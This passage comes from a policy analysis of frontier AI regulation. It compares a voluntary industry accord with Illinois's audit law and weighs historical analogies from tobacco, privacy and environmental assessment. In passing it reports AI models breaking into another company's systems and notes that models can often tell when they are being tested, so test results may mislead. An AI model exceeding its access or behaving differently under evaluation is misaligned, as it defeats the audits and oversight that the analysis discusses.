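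There is little sign yet that the accord has reduced demand for a law. After the Democrats' gains in November, members of the new Congress expressed an appetite for regulation that Londono (2026) calls "heavy-handed" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. In the experiments on public opinion, voluntary action cut support for strict laws mainly when a whole industry took part. Voters may not see the accord as industry-wide, because Microsoft and Amazon are outside it, although the six signatories include most of the leading American developers.

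### Evidence that it is preparing one

Besides the sentence about codification, the best evidence comes from the companies. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing they would ever do. In November, Anthropic's chief executive went much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments
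- testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control
- control over the overall pace of development

Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to "formalize" over time.

OpenAI made a related argument in June in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which counted earlier White House commitments among the building blocks of a national system. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's plan would also turn recent state laws into federal law. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry's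 existing practices but keep authority over the requirements.

Most of this support does not come from the accord. Microsoft never signed it, and OpenAI's proposal came before it. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation, and that all three backed independent testing. If Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX supported a binding law, that would be better evidence that taking part in the accord had changed a company's position.

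The accord could still make a law easier to write. If the six companies adopt workable standards in January and auditors learn to test them, legislators will have a method to copy and firms able to apply it. That depends on whether outsiders can see the standards and the results.

### The accord's auditor and the Illinois audit

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, so Congress will have two models to choose from.

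| Point | The accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor must be "independent", which the accord does not define | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other; the fee may not depend on the findings |
| Scope | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports |
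| Publication | Reports go to a board committee, with no duty to publish | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Timing | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for results | Every year from 2028 |
| If the company does not comply | No penalty | A fine |

The Illinois law is stricter than the accord on every point except the scope of the audit. Suppose a company uses a filter to keep a model under test off the internet. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what it promised about the filter in its framework. An auditor under the accord should also check whether the filter works. That check would have been more useful before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. However, the company decides what its controls are meant to do, and it could agree on a narrow scope with the auditor.

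Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that helped design its controls as its assessor. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the gap is clear from the commitment's text.

A federal law based on the accord could therefore weaken existing rules. If Congress copied the four commitments unchanged and displaced state laws, developers would no longer have to publish anything from their audits. The accord would then have prepared a federal law less demanding than Illinois's.

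### What to look for by the end of 2027

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. By the end of 2027, the new Congress will have had almost a full year to act, and the companies' first audits should have produced results.

| Evidence | If the accord is delaying a law | If it is preparing one |
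|---|---|---|
| The companies' minimum standards | They stay private or differ too much to compare | Companies publish them and they become more alike |
| Audit results | Only boards see them | Companies publish summaries and legislators cite them |
| Officials' reasons | They cite the accord as a reason to wait | They cite it as proof that a duty is workable |
| The signatories' lobbying | They back federal pre-emption but oppose penalties | Companies that had not asked for a law support one with penalties |
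| Bills for compulsory review | They lose sponsors who mention the accord | At least one chamber passes a bill that builds on the four commitments |
| Audit rules in a federal bill | Weaker than Illinois's, which the bill displaces | At least as strict as Illinois's |

If there is no federal AI law at the end of 2027, that would not prove the accord delayed one, since a veto could also have stopped it. If both chambers passed a strict bill and Trump vetoed it, that would be evidence against the accord having delayed a law, because demand in Congress would have survived the accord. If a law passed within weeks of another serious incident, that would be little evidence that the accord had prepared the way for it, unless the text drew on the companies' standards or audits.

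## How far do the older cases apply to frontier AI?

The older cases are a fairly good guide to what happens to outside review, exemptions and enforcement once an assessment becomes compulsory. They are a much weaker guide to how strict an AI safety threshold should be, because none of those regimes dealt mainly with a catastrophe that has never happened. Several writers have compared AI with older industries and drawn different lessons.

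### Who has made the comparison

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) treats if-then commitments as prototypes for regulation. Companies would try out tests and safeguards and learn which ones worked. Auditors and formal standards would follow, and legislators could then write rules based on the commitments that had proved workable. Karnofsky thought this might be possible in about two years, though California passed its law after one. He also wrote that developers should face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

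Karnofsky wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that a company can revise its policy whenever it learns something, but that every change to a statute starts a new political fight. Among other things, he suggested a law that would make companies publish their practices, and perhaps undergo audits, while leaving the details to them. The California and Illinois laws are close to this. Karnofsky disclosed in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president.

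Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a similar path in aviation, where company policies grew into best practice over decades and then into binding rules. However, American law has required pilot licences and aircraft certificates since the 1920s, so much of that practice developed under a statute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by experts advising Governor Newsom, draws mainly on past failures. It describes how early decisions about the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels had effects that lasted for decades. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones in a proposed South Dakota bill. Weak federal rules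 then displaced stronger efforts by the states. These cases are better evidence for acting early than for copying companies' own methods, since none of them began with a voluntary assessment that legislators later adopted.

Other researchers have drawn directly on environmental and privacy assessment to propose algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation studies the harm a system might do before anyone uses it. Data & Society warns against defaulting to self-assessment, and against confusing what an assessment measures with the harm people suffer. For example, an assessment can measure whether software that ranks job applicants has different error rates for men and women, but the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. A system can also do harm while working as intended, for instance when accurate facial recognition discourages people from joining a protest.

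Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, puts more weight on fitting the law to the industry. He argues that regulators should learn how engineers develop software, including the "pause points" at which a firm can hand over information, because companies are more likely to comply with a duty that makes sense to them. His advice would make a law easier to follow, whereas following Data & Society's would make it more demanding at the start.

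### Far fewer companies

The German government's test of voluntary due diligence covered more than 7,000 companies, whereas Brookings expected SB 53 to cover between five and eight. Fewer than one in five German companies met the voluntary standard, so a law based on it still required large changes from most of the firms it covered. The AI laws mainly bind companies that had already written frameworks, so copying those frameworks into law changes much less, which makes entrenchment more likely.

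A small group of companies can also forestall stricter rules more easily. Each company can see whether the others are doing their part, and in the experiments on public opinion, support for strict laws fell most when a whole industry acted.

But a small industry also costs less to supervise closely. Europe's privacy regulators doubted that they could read every report on radio tags, but a small team could read every frontier safety framework and question the people who wrote it. If governments pay for such a team, the industry's small size could help to strengthen the law.

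### A much shorter voluntary phase

Mandatory rules followed voluntary ones sooner for frontier AI than in some older cases. California's governor signed SB 53 two years after Anthropic published the first framework. Canada's environmental statute took about 21 years, and more than ten years passed between Britain's privacy handbook and the GDPR's compulsory assessments. But American companies had to follow the OECD's guidance on conflict minerals less than two years after it was published.

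A short voluntary phase favours stronger mandatory rules in one way, because exemptions have less time to become normal before the law is passed. Canada's Crown corporations had been exempt for more than 20 years when the Act preserved their exemption.

The disadvantage is that legislators have little experience to draw on and may copy something that does not work. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as a warning. Its designers had a small, trusted community in mind. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected computers within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed were still there when the network became commercial. A statute is easier to replace than a technical design that millions of machines depend on, so the parallel probably overstates the danger. Even so, the untested parts of an early AI law could stay in place because nobody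 gets round to amending it.

### Risks that are hard to measure

American nuclear regulators estimate the probability that an accident will damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators look at what happened to patients in trials. Karnofsky points out that AI developers have no past cases of the catastrophes they fear and no statistics on how often those catastrophes occur.

More testing does not always settle how risky a model is. Anthropic strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so a reassuring result may not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use.

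When it is hard to measure whether a standard is adequate, the standard is more likely to stay in place, because a regulator that wants to raise it usually has to show that it is too low. The company cannot prove that it is high enough either, but it stays in force while they argue. Bank supervisors could at least compare a model's predicted losses with the bank's actual results, yet it still took a financial crisis to bring general limits on the models.

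The rarity of the harm makes this worse. Suppose one developer's precautions leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another's leave a 0.1% chance. There is still about a 90% chance that neither will have had a catastrophe after ten years. A regulator looking only at their records would probably see no difference, and both developers could say their voluntary measures had worked.

Visible disasters often helped bring about the older laws. The French law on supply chains followed the collapse of a building full of garment workers. But frequent harm does not guarantee a strong law. Researchers had good evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, yet the first warning on cigarette packets came more than a decade later and was weak.

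Near misses can partly replace disasters as a reason for stricter rules. OpenAI asked California for such rules after its models broke into another company's systems, although nobody was hurt. Rare harm is therefore less likely to lead to entrenchment if companies must report near misses, which the state laws mostly do not require.

### Regulators that depend on companies

Selbst argues that companies will always have some discretion over impact assessments, because these rely on information and expertise that only a system's creators have. Regulators need companies to cooperate, and companies have reasons to interpret their duties narrowly. Researchers at Data & Society, quoted in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, worry less about falsified reports than about "the capacity of industry to define the methods and metrics", which could let a company report honestly on the wrong things.

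In an extreme example from the fossil fuel industry, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Independent scientists had reached similar conclusions without access to the company's work. Outsiders would find it harder to independently reach a developer's conclusions about a frontier model, because they cannot build one of their own to study.

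European privacy authorities were in a better position, because they knew enough about data protection to judge the industry's draft method for radio tags. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* draws a similar contrast within AI. Courts in several American states use a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool's owner keeps the method secret, but any trained statistician could check it if a court ordered disclosure. With a frontier model, even full access to the weights and training records may not reveal how it will behave. The paper compares only six ways of governing AI, all rated by one person, and cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions.

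Dependence on company expertise favours entrenchment, because regulators who cannot design a better test will tend to accept the one companies already use. It could favour strengthening later if regulators learn from the documents that companies must produce. Selbst counts this learning among the main purposes of an assessment, but regulators would need technical staff to do it.

### Rules that go out of date

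A fixed rule, such as SB 53's computing threshold, can become weaker without anyone amending it. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance, and that they can improve a model's performance by running it for longer on each question. If this continues, more and more models that could do the same harm as those now covered will fall below the threshold. Environmental law has had less of this problem, because a dam of a given size floods about as much land as it did 30 years ago.

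The same problem affects checks on compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

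Rapid change makes entrenchment more likely and more harmful when a statute contains a fixed number. The effect is harder to predict when a law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, because companies can quickly tighten or loosen them. Rapid change makes strengthening more likely only if a public body can raise the standard without a new statute.

Regulators in other industries have found ways to revisit their rules and approvals. American regulators re-evaluate pesticides already on the market, and officials regularly revise building codes as engineering improves. The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure for approving planned changes to AI medical devices that will evolve after they go on sale. But most of those devices do one narrow task, and by early 2025 the agency had not authorised any based on generative AI, so nobody knows how well its approach would work for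 frontier models.

### The case against using analogies

Critics of historical analogies would say that these differences make the comparison unreliable. They have developed this argument most fully for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology that governments developed, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Inspectors can look for uranium more easily than for software. The bombing of Hiroshima also left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons, but experts still disagree about the risks of AI.

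Some objections apply to any use of history. Each event happened only once, so nobody can observe what a different decision would have led to. The surviving records may also be biased, and people can choose the cases that suit them. Someone who wants strict AI rules can cite tobacco, while an opponent can cite the EU's due diligence directive, which legislators cut back before any company had to comply.

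Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are quite different, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid mistakes, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, many researchers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some of them worked out why its methods would not suit software, and this led them to propose controls on advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that few companies make.

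This is a good defence of analogies as a source of ideas and warnings, but it does not justify using them to predict how likely an outcome is. Hatz also included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it is unsurprising that their authors found it useful.

Analogies based on people's incentives are more reliable than those based on technology. Canadian departments and Anthropic both had a reason to avoid findings that would have seriously harmed them, even though dams and language models have little in common.

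Comparing AI rules across countries avoids the technological differences between AI and the older cases. Since August 2023, a month before Anthropic published its framework, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues report that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, while the country's most detailed framework for catastrophic risks is voluntary. Starting early with mandatory rules therefore did not, by itself, lead to binding thresholds for catastrophic risk. This comparison also has limits, because China's political system differs greatly from California's.

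### What legislators can carry over

Some design choices depend mainly on incentives and institutions, so they should transfer to AI better than any particular safety threshold would.

| Design choice | Evidence from an older case | What frontier AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review, with the power to reject | Privacy authorities refused a draft with no risk assessment, and industry added one within ten months | Reviewers with technical skill and access to confidential information |
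| Scheduled revision | A compulsory review of Canada's Act led to amendments that ended the Crown corporations' exemption | Reviews at least every year, and a public body that can act on them |
| A minimum level set by the regulator | The Basel output floor limits how far banks' own models can reduce their capital | Minimum steps first, since nobody can yet measure the risk well |
| A right for outsiders to go to court | A conservation group's lawsuit made Canada's Guidelines Order enforceable | A change to SB 53, under which only the attorney general can sue |

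Outside review has the strongest support, but its value depends on what the reviewer may question. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking those the company selected. The Illinois audit gives auditors less freedom than that. Brundage and colleagues also say the most rigorous audits they describe, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

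Scheduled revision is useful but easier to waste, as Canada partly did when its review left self-assessment in place.

The case for a right to sue also draws on research into algorithmic assessment. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from environmental assessment that how a law makes organisations answerable to the public matters more than what their reports must contain. The Canadian rulings fit that view, since the text of the Guidelines Order did not change when judges began to enforce it. But lawsuits can be slow, as they were over the Rafferty dam.

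A regulator can set minimum steps without a precise estimate of catastrophic risk. It could require every developer to give outside evaluators at least 20 working days with a new model, as the EU Code recommends, or to protect model weights against criminals and insiders. An inspector can check compliance with either requirement. To limit the risk itself, the regulator would have to wait for better measurement or rely on its own judgement in the meantime.
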